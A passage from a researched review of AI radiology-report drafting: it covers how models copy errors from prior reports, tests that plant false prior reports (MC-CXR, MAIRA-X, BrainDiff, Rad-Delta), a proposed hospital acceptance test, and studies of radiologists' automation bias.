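Developers must also decide how many earlier studies to give the model. Most models in Zhou and colleagues' review receive only the latest one, partly because older studies can mislead the model and partly to keep the prompt short. Some receive two, one receives up to five, and a diagnostic model called HIST-AID uses an average of 11 reports and 13 images per patient. A longer history could expose an error if it includes a correct report from before the mistake. But if several radiologists have repeated the mistake, the extra reports may contain it too.

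Zhou and colleagues report that models given earlier studies consistently outperformed the same models without them. In their own trial, adding earlier material raised BLEU-4, a measure of shared word sequences, from 0.088 to 0.184. That score would also rise if a model copied a radiologist's habitual phrases from one report to the next. Model design also matters. When developers removed the component that combines old and new images, F1 fell from 0.441 to 0.402 in one model but only from 0.369 to 0.360 in Libra.

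The review lists five limitations of this research:

- Most studies draw on MIMIC-CXR and reuse the same patients in several training examples, which biases models toward short-term changes.
- Few models take account of the time between examinations.
- Developers lack good ways to filter out irrelevant old material.
- Many models do not align the anatomy in the old and new images.
- Researchers lack well-validated measures of whether a draft describes change correctly.

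Some existing measures only count matching words for change. A draft that calls the effusion larger and the nodule stable could get full marks when the effusion is actually stable and the nodule larger. The list does not include the possibility that the prior report is wrong.

### Why training can reward copying

Successive reports on the same patient often resemble each other because many findings persist and radiologists reuse their wording. A model can therefore predict much of the next report from the last one, and training can strongly reward it for doing so.

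Suppose the prior report contains "small left effusion" and the radiologist writes "unchanged small left effusion" in the new one. Without the prior report, a model might assign a probability of 0.4 to "small", because the radiologist could have written "tiny" or "moderate", 0.5 to "left" and 0.6 to "effusion". The product is 0.12, so the loss on these three words is 2.12 (using natural logarithms). A model that copies the words from the prior report might assign them 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, which gives a product of 0.81 and a loss of 0.21. Copying reduces the loss by 1.91 without any use of the new image.

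Only the word "unchanged" depends on a comparison with the new image. Suppose that nine in ten such effusions in the training data are unchanged, and that for the tenth the radiologist writes "resolved". A model that doesn't use the image can give "unchanged" a probability of 0.9 and "resolved" 0.1 every time, for an average loss of 0.33 on this word. Reading the image perfectly could reduce the loss by at most 0.33, about a sixth of the reduction from copying the other three words.

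Training still favors a model that uses the image, because it will recognize some of the resolved effusions. With enough examples of change, a model may learn to do this well. But judging a faint shadow is harder to learn than copying the earlier report, and it helps only in the few follow-up reports where copying would be wrong.

The model's errors in *Utilizing Longitudinal Chest X-Rays and Reports to Pre-Fill Radiology Reports* fit this account. When a finding had the same status in the prior report and the radiologist's new one, the model's draft agreed 88.96% of the time. When the status had changed, for example because air around the lung had disappeared, the draft was wrong 84.42% of the time. By comparison, a program that copied every status from the prior report would be right in every unchanged case and wrong in every changed one. As with radiologists' repeated misses, difficulty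 could also explain the pattern, since changed findings may be harder to detect.

Developers can add a training task that requires the model to identify changes between studies. RECAP, a model in Zhou and colleagues' review, also learns to classify the new images as better, stable or worse compared with the old ones. Removing this task lowered F1 only from 0.393 to 0.386. The effect on changed findings may be larger, since an F1 score over all findings would mostly reflect unchanged ones.

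The incentive is worse when the training reports contain carried-forward errors. If the three reports that left out the inhaled dental crown were in the training data, a model that correctly described the crown would have a higher loss than one that omitted it. Tests that treat signed reports as correct have the same flaw.

Choosing among finished drafts can also favor those that repeat an error from the prior report. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *Transition-Aware best-of-N sampling for Longitudinal Chest X-ray Reports*, had general-purpose models write five drafts for each examination. Their method selects the draft whose differences from the prior report most resemble those in 22,745 pairs of successive real reports. It is meant to reject drafts that omit a chronic finding without explanation or invent a sudden worsening. On one measure of clinical content, the selected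 impressions scored on average 11% higher than randomly chosen ones. But if the chronic finding was never there, the correct draft omits it. The method compares only texts, so it cannot distinguish this correction from a careless omission and may well reject the better draft.

### MAIRA-X and its blinded review

MAIRA-X receives the previous frontal image and the full prior report, along with the current frontal and side views and the sections of the current report that state the reason for the examination and the studies used for comparison. Sharma and colleagues included the earlier image and report because doing so in experiments with MAIRA-2, the model's predecessor, made descriptions of change more accurate and reduced hallucinated comparisons.

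The dataset contains 2,427,411 chest X-ray studies of 744,860 Mayo Clinic patients from 2007 to 2023. The developers trained the model on 1,964,699 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. About 70% of the studies came with earlier ones. The developers removed reports that said only "stable exam" or "no change", because training on them would have rewarded the model for predicting only stability. Still, one of the drafts printed in the paper includes the sentence "Remainder unchanged", which covers every finding the draft doesn't name.

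There is evidence that MAIRA-X does more than copy when it describes medical lines and tubes. Its developers tested whether it correctly described each device as new, moved, removed, unchanged or unclear. It achieved an F1 of 86.0 out of 100, against 76.7 for MAIRA-2. This version of F1 gives each category equal weight, so a model that always wrote "unchanged" would score badly. However, the score covers only devices that appeared in both the draft and the radiologist's report. The result also may not carry over to signs of disease, because a tube is usually easier to see than a faint shadow in the lung.

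Nine Mayo Clinic radiologists, including three trainees, then reviewed drafts and original reports without knowing which were which. Three reviewers assessed each report. Half of the 600 studies came from the expected mix of patients, and the other half all involved lines or tubes. The analysis covers the 561 studies with complete reviews. Errors counted as critical if they might affect the patient's care or safety.

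| Result of the review | Original reports | MAIRA-X drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Critical error after a second review by senior radiologists | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence that needed correction | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Acceptable without changes | 84.6% | 79.3% |

Sharma and colleagues describe the drafts as having slightly more critical errors than the originals, which is fair for the first row, where the difference is 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.9). But reviewers often disagreed, and most errors were flagged by only one of the three. When the three most senior radiologists re-examined the errors flagged as critical and decided by majority, the drafts had about 2.6 times as many critical errors as the originals. Omissions also account for more of the gap than faulty sentences do.

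These figures measure average quality, so they don't show how the model behaves when the prior report is wrong. The reviewers saw the current images and any earlier ones, so they could catch false statements about change. But the paper does not separate cases with a correct prior report from cases with an incorrect one, or trace errors in the drafts back to earlier reports. A model that copied every serious error from prior reports could have the same overall error rate as one that copied none but made more mistakes of its own.

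The study was also too small to include, by chance, enough wrong prior reports to reveal the difference. If prior reports contain critical errors about as often as the original reports in the review did (1.2% to 3.0%), only about 7 to 17 of the 561 studies would have had a prior report with a critical error. Even if MAIRA-X had repeated all of those errors, its drafts would still have been free of critical errors in more than 95% of the reviews. To measure the risk, researchers need many more such cases, which they can create by giving the model deliberately false prior reports.

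## Testing whether a model follows the prior report against the image

To find out whether a model follows the image or the prior report, a tester has to make the two disagree. The tester starts with a current image whose correct reading is known and records the model's answer from that image alone. The tester then asks the same question about the image twice more, once with a true prior report and once with a version that contains a planted error. Only the report differs between these runs, so if a correct answer becomes wrong, the report is the likely cause, though random variation in the model's answers could also explain the change.

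Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, measure the outcome with two rates:

Switch-to-wrong rate = W / C

Context-aligned error rate = F / W

C is the number of cases that the model reads correctly from the image alone. W is how many of those it gets wrong once the tester adds a report or other material. F is how many of those wrong answers match the one the false material suggests. Suppose an image shows pneumonia and the false prior report describes edema (fluid in the lung tissue). If the model changes its answer to edema, the case counts towards both W and F. If it changes to fracture, the case counts only towards W, because the report didn't suggest fracture. Cases that the model misreads from the image alone don't count, since they have no correct reading to overturn.

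### MC-CXR: 240 radiographs and ten models

Lee and colleagues selected 240 chest radiographs of 233 patients from MIMIC-CXR, each with the patient's previous radiograph and report. For each image, a model had to choose one of 12 labels (11 abnormalities or "No Finding"). A radiologist confirmed the correct label for each image, correcting the dataset's label in 26 cases. The radiologist also picked a wrong label that was clinically plausible but did not appear in the current report.

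To falsify a prior report, the radiologist rewrote the passages that supported the correct label so that they supported the wrong one. Everything else stayed the same, including location, side, severity, wording about time and the findings described as absent. For example, "moderate right effusion, unchanged" might become "moderate right consolidation, unchanged". The radiologist used the same method to falsify the stated reason for the examination and a preliminary note on the current image. The test also included two misleading visual additions, a prior radiograph from another patient who had the wrong finding and an arrow on the current image pointing away from the true finding.

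The ten models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, five general-purpose open models and two medical ones. The table gives averages across the ten.

| Material added | Correct answers overturned by the true version | Correct answers overturned by the false version | Share of the latter errors that match the false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Reason for the examination | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
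| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Prior image | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Of 100 images that a model first reads correctly, it misreads about 61 after receiving a false prior report. About 39 of those 61 wrong answers repeat the report's false finding, and 22 are other mistakes. With a false preliminary note, the model misreads 78 images, and about 67 of those answers repeat the note. With a prior image from another patient, it misreads 36, but only about 6 of those answers match the finding in that image. This match rate of 18.0% is only modestly above the 9% expected if the model picked one of the 11 wrong labels at random. These models often adopt the finding in a misleading text, but mostly make other errors when an image misleads them. Part of this gap may be because the images gave weaker cues, since Lee and colleagues did not check how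 easily a model could recognize the wrong finding in the other patient's image.

The patient's own, unaltered prior report still overturns 28 of the 100 correct answers. Some of these reports probably describe a condition that has since changed, because the researchers did not require them to agree with the current image. A model that repeats an outdated finding also fails to detect interval change. But authentic reports helped overall, raising average accuracy across all 240 cases from 23.7% with the image alone to 33.2%. Falsified reports lowered it to 13.3%. A hospital that withholds prior reports from such models therefore avoids copied errors but also loses some correct answers.

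### Weak readers, forced answers and the wording of the prompt

The models read the images poorly. Their accuracy from the image alone ranged from 8.3%, which is what guessing among 12 labels would give, to 35.8%. Llama 3.2 scored lowest, with 20 correct answers, most of them probably lucky guesses. When a report changes a lucky guess, it doesn't override a reading of the image. The averages nevertheless give Llama's 20 cases as much weight as the 86 that the best reader, NV-Reason-CXR, got right. A model that can barely read an image also does better, on average, by following the text. A drafting product that reads images well may be harder to mislead, so the 60.9% can't be assumed to hold for such a product without testing it.

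The answer format may also have inflated the rates. Each model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not express doubt or point out that the report and the image disagreed. A free-text draft would allow both, although models may not do either. When Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) offered leading models an "Unsure" option in a test on unusual anatomy, reported in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, the models chose it in only about 3% of cases.

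One radiologist, one of the paper's authors, selected the labels and falsified the texts. A second radiologist checked 51 cases and agreed that every false prior report implied the intended wrong finding. But this reader confirmed the correct label in only 43 cases, so some answers scored as wrong may have been defensible. The reader considered the false finding plausible in only 31 cases and was undecided about most of the others. Implausible reports should be easier to reject, which may have lowered the switch rates. It is also unknown whether the models had seen these public images during training.

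In a pilot with GPT-5.5, Lee and colleagues then tested whether different instructions would help. With the original instructions, the false prior report overturned 40 of the model's 73 correct answers (54.8%). Telling the model that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference (57.5%). Telling it to prefer the image when other material disagreed reduced the rate to 37.0%. The same instruction reduced the rate for false preliminary notes from 76.7% to 41.1%. A warning about conflict is therefore worth including, but more than a third of the correct answers still changed. The researchers did not repeat the runs with true reports, so they cannot rule out that the warning also made the model disregard useful information.

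### What later tests add

The closed models in MC-CXR date from May 2026 or earlier. Their developers have since released newer ones, but no MC-CXR results for these appear to be available. The closest later test is in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Neuro-VL, a model for brain scans. Neuro-VL's strongest competitor in that study was GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-5.5, so the study can't show whether the newest models do better.

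Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Neuro-VL on 246 brain MRI studies that showed either a glioma (a type of brain tumor) or an infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel). When the prompt named the correct diagnosis, GPT-5.4 gave a compatible interpretation 99.6% of the time. When the prompt named a wrong diagnosis, this rate fell to 44.5%. Neuro-VL's rate fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. The baseline prompt already contained the right answer, so these results are not switch-to-wrong rates.

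Misleading background caused fewer errors than a wrong diagnosis built into the question. The background described symptoms, presumed findings on earlier imaging or a suspected disease, and was followed by a neutral request. Depending on the kind of background, GPT-5.4 interpreted 70.3% to 86.2% of cases correctly, and Neuro-VL 86.6% to 95.9%. Neuro-VL's developers had trained it on examples in which the question made a false assumption and the model answer corrected it. This may explain its resistance, but the model also specializes in brain imaging, and the study did not separate the two effects. Some training examples included prior reports, but the main tests of follow-up reading supplied only the old and new images. The developers did not test what happens when the full prior report is wrong.

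A model may also say it rejects a false document and then adopt its conclusion. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, showed four small open models a fabricated prescription with a wrong diagnosis while a simulated user argued for it. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription and gave the right answer, but in 362 of those (40%) it later switched to the wrong one. Arguing with a user for several turns is unlike drafting a report, but the result is a good reason to score a draft by its conclusion, regardless of any cautious language around it.

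A hospital also cannot rely on the model to flag a conflict between the report and the image. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) investigated why models fail to say that a report contradicts an X-ray, and found no evidence that they detect the contradiction internally and conceal it. The mismatch seemed to register only as uncertainty, and the models gave less weight to the image when it did not match the report.

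### Exchanging texts and images between patients

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. Half were normal, and half showed one of five conditions. The models had to decide whether each was abnormal, using the image and an accompanying text. The researchers then replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient in the opposite group. They always measured accuracy against the original patient's label.

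| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original image and text | 83% | 83% |
| Original text only | 83% | 83% |
| Original image only | 67% | 68% |
| Original image, another patient's text | 18% | 17% |
| Another patient's image, original text | 82% | 82% |

The 82% in the last row is a bad result because the models give almost the same answers as before, even though the image now shows the opposite of what the text implies. The accuracies also imply that another patient's text made at least 78% of GPT-5's correct answers wrong. The paper's formula defines the flip rate as the share of correct answers that became wrong. If the reported flip rate for GPT-5, 61.9%, follows that definition, it is too low to fit the accuracies.

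The exchanged text in this experiment always belongs to the current examination, although the paper calls it a clinical history in some places and a report in others. The high accuracy from the text alone suggests that it often revealed the findings. The result therefore applies more directly to a wrong preliminary note on the current scan than to a wrong report on an earlier one, and it agrees with MC-CXR, where false notes did the most damage. Following the text is sensible for a model that is right 83% of the time from text and 67% from images, but it becomes dangerous when the text is wrong and nothing else in the process catches the mistake. An instruction to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference, and neither did a similar instruction in the GPT-5.5 pilot.

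Restrepo and colleagues tested the effect of earlier reports in a separate experiment. They used GPT-5 to write up to five reports per patient, dated 3 to 12 months before the current study. Four described unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, and the fifth was an earlier chest X-ray report that contradicted the patient's current state. If the current radiograph was abnormal, all the invented reports were normal, and vice versa. The reports had little effect on the leading models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, and the reports overturned fewer than 3% of correct answers. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%.

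The leading models still had the correct text for the current examination, so they could reject the old chest report without relying on the image. The experiment therefore does not show that they resist a false prior report, but it does suggest that they can distinguish dated material from current material when both are in the prompt.

Two other studies checked whether answers depend on the image. *ModaLens* (2026) swapped the images for 3,199 MIMIC-CXR cases in which the model also received a report. Only 1.41% of answers changed when the image preceded the text in the prompt, and 2.84% when the text came first. In a smaller trial, a blank image left 195 of 200 answers unchanged. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about radiographs. Four systems that used the image kept about half of their correct answers when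 a radiograph with the opposite label replaced the original. A model can evidently score well while making little use of the image, so a test of a drafting product should change the images as well as the text.

### Testing statements about change

A test with one label per image can't assess how a draft describes interval change. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (Patel and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a drafting model, BrainDiff, and a metric for interval change, Rad-Delta. BrainDiff receives two brain MRI studies of the same patient and the report on the earlier one.

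Patel and Liu included a baseline that any buyer can reproduce, which is to submit the prior report unchanged as the new one. On a common score for shared medical terms and the relations between them, this copy got 0.242 and BrainDiff got 0.244. At a second site, the copy got 0.262 and beat every model, including BrainDiff at 0.205. Patel and Liu also measured whether each report correctly indicated that something was new, worse, better or resolved, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the main site, the copy scored 0.009 and BrainDiff scored 0.266, which is still far from perfect. A vendor whose product barely beats the copied report on the first kind of score has not shown that the product reads scans.

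Patel and Liu removed wording about change from the prior reports before giving them to the models, which cut the share of reports with any such statement from 85.9% to 2.5%. An old sentence such as "the tumor has grown" compares two earlier scans, but a model that repeats it will often be right, because a growing tumor tends to keep growing. Removing such sentences keeps models from being right just by copying them. It probably also explains much of the copied report's near-zero score, since a text without change wording can hardly report a change. Reports in hospital archives do contain such wording, so a model that performs well on edited reports may still copy outdated statements of change in practice.

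To see whether BrainDiff compared the two scans, the researchers swapped them and left the prior report unchanged. They used 955 pairs in which the radiologist had reported either worsening or improvement, but not both. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen worsened case looks more like worsening, according to the generated report, than a randomly chosen improved case does. Guessing gives 0.5. BrainDiff scored 0.714 with the scans in the right order and 0.409 after the swap. The score would have stayed at 0.714 if BrainDiff had ignored the scans, and fallen to about 0.286 (1 − 0.714) if its statements about direction had depended entirely on their order. The actual drop was about 70% of that size. MAIRA-2, the predecessor of MAIRA-X, fell from 0.607 to 0.531 on 534 pairs of chest radiographs, so its reports depended to some extent on the order of the images, but it was not good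 at judging direction even when the order was right.

Much of BrainDiff's apparent skill at describing change came from text. In a separate comparison on validation data, a version trained without scans scored 0.158 for change, compared with 0.236 for the full model. If the text describes an aggressive tumor, "worse" is a good guess even without a scan. The version trained without scans would presumably make the same guess if the prior report had described the wrong disease.

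### Why common metrics reward a wrong change

Most automatic metrics compare a draft with the radiologist's report and count what they share. Suppose the radiologist wrote "The left frontal lesion is larger." A draft that says "The left frontal lesion is smaller" shares five of the six words but states the opposite. "The mass in the left frontal lobe has grown" is correct but shares only three. Metrics that extract medical terms have a similar problem. RadGraph-XL, a widely used extraction tool, labels "larger" as an observation about the lesion, but not as a change in a particular direction. In Patel and Liu's brain MRI tests of its score, the report with the wrong change scored higher than a faithful paraphrase in more than 99% of comparisons.

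Rad-Delta first assigns every finding a status: new, worsened, improved, stable, resolved or no statement about change. It then matches findings in the draft with findings in the radiologist's report by anatomy and wording. For each matched pair, it calculates

Agreement = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

where p and q are the probabilities of a given status in the two reports, and the sum runs over all statuses, with "stable" and "no statement" merged into one. If the radiologist's finding is certainly worsened and the draft's is 80% worsened and 20% stable, agreement is 0.8. If one is certainly worsened and the other certainly improved, it is 0. A change that appears in only one of the reports also scores 0.

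Rad-Delta ranked a harmless rewording above a wrong change 85% of the time on brain MRI reports when the errors came from simple editing rules, compared with at most 66% for the other metrics. When a language model wrote more natural errors, Rad-Delta's rate fell to 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, though every other metric scored below 50%. Its change labels agreed well with radiologist-verified labels for chest X-ray reports, but radiologists have not yet validated it on brain MRI. A hospital can use Rad-Delta to screen large numbers of drafts, but people should still check important statements of change.

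General report metrics are also weak substitutes for a radiologist's judgment. *ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with the number of errors two radiologists found in 100 generated chest X-ray reports. The strength of the correlation was 0.12 for BLEU-4, 0.17 for a score based on RadGraph and 0.42 for GREEN, which uses a language model to look for clinical errors. The paper's own metric reached 0.45, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in errors between reports.

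Automatic labels of change are least reliable when an omission in an earlier report may have been carried forward. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) notes that the labels may miss a reported progression if the first report never mentioned the abnormality. The inhaled dental crown, for example, was not mentioned in the first report.

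### An acceptance test for a hospital

Published results can't replace a local test. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a report-writing model that scored an F1 of 0.483 for clinical findings on MIMIC-CXR and 0.071 on 22 examinations from a local hospital. The local sample was tiny, but a drop that large would make the benchmark result useless to the hospital.

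No regulator or professional body has set a pass mark for carried-forward errors in AI drafts, so the numbers proposed here are a judgment about acceptable risk. The hospital needs 200 follow-up examinations in which one important finding has been reliably confirmed or ruled out by a biopsy, later imaging, or two radiologists who agreed without seeing the prior report. In 100 cases the finding is present, and the falsified prior report omits it or describes it as harmless. In the other 100 it is absent, and the falsified report lists it as present. The finding should have the same status in the old images as in the new ones. Otherwise the altered report might be wrong about the past in a way that doesn't affect the test, or a true report might be out of date.

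A radiologist plants one error in each prior report, modeled on mistakes in the hospital's own files, and leaves the rest of the report unchanged. The product should run with the same version, instructions and inputs as in daily use, but outside the patient record. If it normally receives old images, it should receive them in every run.

| Run | What the product receives | Result that should stop deployment |
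|---|---|---|
| Baseline, done twice | 200 examinations without the prior report | Fewer than 150 drafts are right about the key finding in the first run |
| True report | The same examinations with an accurate prior report | At least 10 fewer drafts are right than in the first baseline run |
| False report | The same examinations with the falsified prior report | More than 7 of 150 drafts repeat the planted error |
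| Exchanged images | 50 other pairs with an obvious change, first in the right order and then reversed, with the prior report unchanged | More than 5 drafts still describe the original direction after the exchange |

The false-report run uses the first 150 cases that the product got right at baseline, taken in a random order fixed beforehand. Seven repeated errors in 150 cases is a rate of 4.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 9.4%, so the true rate is probably below 10%. If most of the seven errors are of one kind, either omissions or false alarms, the hospital should add more cases of that kind before deciding. The last run applies only to products that compare old and new images.

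Suppose 2% of prior reports contain a serious error, which is within the 1.2% to 3.0% that reviewers found in the original reports in the MAIRA-X study. A model at the 10% limit would repeat an error in 2 of every 1,000 follow-up drafts. A model that repeats 39% of the errors, roughly the average in MC-CXR, would do so in about 8 of every 1,000. The number that reach signed reports depends on how often radiologists catch them. A hospital that wants the probable repeat rate to be below 5% should accept no more than 2 repeated errors among the 150.

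Two reviewers who don't know which run a draft came from should mark the key finding as present, absent or uncertain. A draft that adopts the planted error counts as a repeat, even if it adds a caution. If a draft describes the image correctly and mentions that the prior report disagrees, it counts as correct. The two baseline runs show how often drafts change for no reason, which can be more often than a buyer expects. When Lee and colleagues repeated their false-report run on GPT-5.5 with the same instructions, 5 of its 73 answers changed.

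If the product also reads the reason for the examination, the hospital should repeat the false-report run with the error planted in that text instead, under the same limit. A product that fails only when it receives false text could still be useful with that input switched off, provided it passes the remaining runs that way. The hospital has to repeat the test with new cases after every change to the model or its instructions, because a pass applies only to the version tested.

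## Reviewing AI suggestions and drafts: how often radiologists catch the errors

A product that passes the acceptance test may still repeat up to one in ten of the errors in prior reports, and it will make mistakes of its own. The radiologist who edits and signs the draft is supposed to catch both. Most experiments on how well radiologists do this have used single suggestions, such as a mark on a mammogram, because researchers can easily plant a wrong one and score the response. Fewer studies have used whole drafts, and they mostly measure the overall quality of the signed reports and the time radiologists spend on them.

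### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast imaging. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms with a correct suggestion and 45.5% of those with a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These gaps overstate the harm of wrong suggestions, because they also include the help that correct ones gave.

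Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the harm against unaided reading. Ten readers from the breast screening program of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's commercial software, which marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14, marked harmless tissue in another 14, and was right about the other 32, of which 26 had cancer and six did not.

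For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The same readers had found most of these cancers without AI, so difficulty can't explain the drop.

On the 14 healthy mammograms that the software falsely marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this to mean that radiologists' skepticism towards positive marks is reasonably well calibrated. That is generous, because even with AI a typical reader would have recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women for further tests.

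A false mark may even reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers found suspicious without AI. After the software put three marks on it, with scores of only 10% and 35%, that number fell to two. Readers may have taken the low scores to mean that nothing serious was there.

Both results may instead have occurred because the readers became generally less willing to recall women in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Such an order effect is possible because everyone read without AI first. The 26 cancers that the software marked correctly provide a check, since a general reluctance to recall would have lowered sensitivity for those too.

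Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. In one group of cases, fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie reports this second result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and Hall report it for the false marks.

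The researchers conclude that readers searched less where the software marked nothing and so overlooked lesions. But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found without the software. Some readers probably looked at the tumor and dismissed it because it had no mark. The drop is also an average over the whole image, so it could have been larger at the tumor itself. Training radiologists to search thoroughly does little to help those who already look at the right spot but dismiss what they see.

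AI can also draw attention to the right place. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025), 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, the radiologists were more accurate overall with AI and spent more time on the regions that contained lesions. Their reading time did not change noticeably, so they presumably spent less time on the rest of the breast. This shift helps when the AI marks a tumor, but leaves less attention for a tumor it doesn't mark.

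### Advice before and after the first reading

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested whether the timing of the advice matters. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the simulation. Six breast radiologists at a cancer institute in Milan read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They first read them alone, then with AI recommendations, and finally with the same kind of recommendations plus heatmaps. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one step, which made them wrong but plausible.

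In each AI phase, six radiologists read 60 altered cases, for a total of 360 readings. They saw the AI's recommendation first in half of these readings and recorded their own judgment before seeing it in the other half. When they saw the recommendation first, they followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), which the researchers call automation bias. When they recorded their own judgment first, they changed a correct judgment to the wrong category in 61 of 180 (33.9%), which the researchers call anchoring-related revision bias.

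The 36.1% probably includes some ordinary mistakes, because a radiologist who agrees with wrong advice might have chosen the same category without it, especially when the correct and suggested categories are adjacent. The 33.9% is better evidence of influence, because in each of these readings the radiologist had recorded the right answer before seeing the AI's advice and then abandoned it. Even this figure may understate the influence, since the 180 readings presumably include some in which the first judgment was already wrong. When the six radiologists read unaltered cases alone, they were right 86.2% of the time. If that rate also holds here, about 155 of the 180 first judgments were correct, and the radiologists abandoned 39% of them.

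When wrong advice came first, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of readings (25) and the most experienced in 30.0% (18). Each group had only two radiologists, so one unusually trusting person could account for the difference. The share of wrong advice was also far higher than in any product a hospital would buy, and half of the mammograms showed cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers present their figures as a demonstration that wrong advice misleads radiologists, not as an estimate of how often this happens in screening.

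### What heatmaps change

A heatmap colors the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's output, so that the radiologist can judge whether the AI responded to the lesion or to something irrelevant. In 32 of 180 readings with heatmaps (17.8%), the radiologists in Milan followed wrong advice that came first, and in 31 of 180 (17.2%) they gave up a correct judgment. Both rates were about half what they were without heatmaps.

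The study measured a reduction in both biases with the heatmaps, though some accounts give the impression that they had the opposite effect. The AuntMinnieEurope headline that AI can make an error "more persuasive" comes from a remark about confident algorithms in general by Filippo Pesapane, who led the study. His opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* does warn that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing, but this is advice to trainees about a possible danger.

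The reduction may be smaller than the raw drop from 36.1% to 18%. After statistical adjustment, heatmaps multiplied the odds of automation bias by 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which would lower the original 36.1% rate to about 24%. The heatmap phase also came last, when the radiologists had already seen the same mammograms twice and had more practice with the AI. Some may have noticed by then that its advice was often wrong.

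In an earlier experiment, Jabbour and colleagues found little benefit from explanations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who received systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who also received an explanation. The difference was not statistically significant.

Even if heatmaps work well for mammograms, they can't work as well for draft reports. A product can link the sentence "nodule in the right upper lobe" to a spot on the scan for the radiologist to check, but if the draft leaves out the nodule, there is no sentence to link. When a model copies "stable scar" from the prior report, an image heatmap will still highlight part of the lung, even though the words came from the old text. The explanation would have to cover the text input as well to expose the copying.

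### When radiologists distrust the machine

Radiologists sometimes reject wrong advice, and they are sometimes warier of software than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), either an AI or a radiologist gave the first opinion on a mammogram before a second reader gave theirs. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Consultants, by contrast, seemed to accept trainee drafts too easily. But the second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a radiologist (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

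Experience seems to help most against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on scans of the brain's blood vessels. On some scans, the AI had falsely marked a harmless variation. The three inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without the marks but only seven with them. For the moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for the very experienced ones it stayed at 19. Experience helped less in the study by Taib and colleagues, where the AI's error was a missing mark.

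When AI software fails to mark a finding or leaves it out of a draft report, nothing shows the radiologist where to check. Omissions may therefore be the most dangerous errors that drafting software makes, although researchers have not yet confirmed that the result for marks also applies to text.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists reports on 15 invented breast cases, with AI estimates of cancer risk. Wrong estimates changed what the trainees would do for the patient even when the BI-RADS category was right. A radiologist who checks only the findings in a draft could therefore miss bad advice elsewhere in the report.

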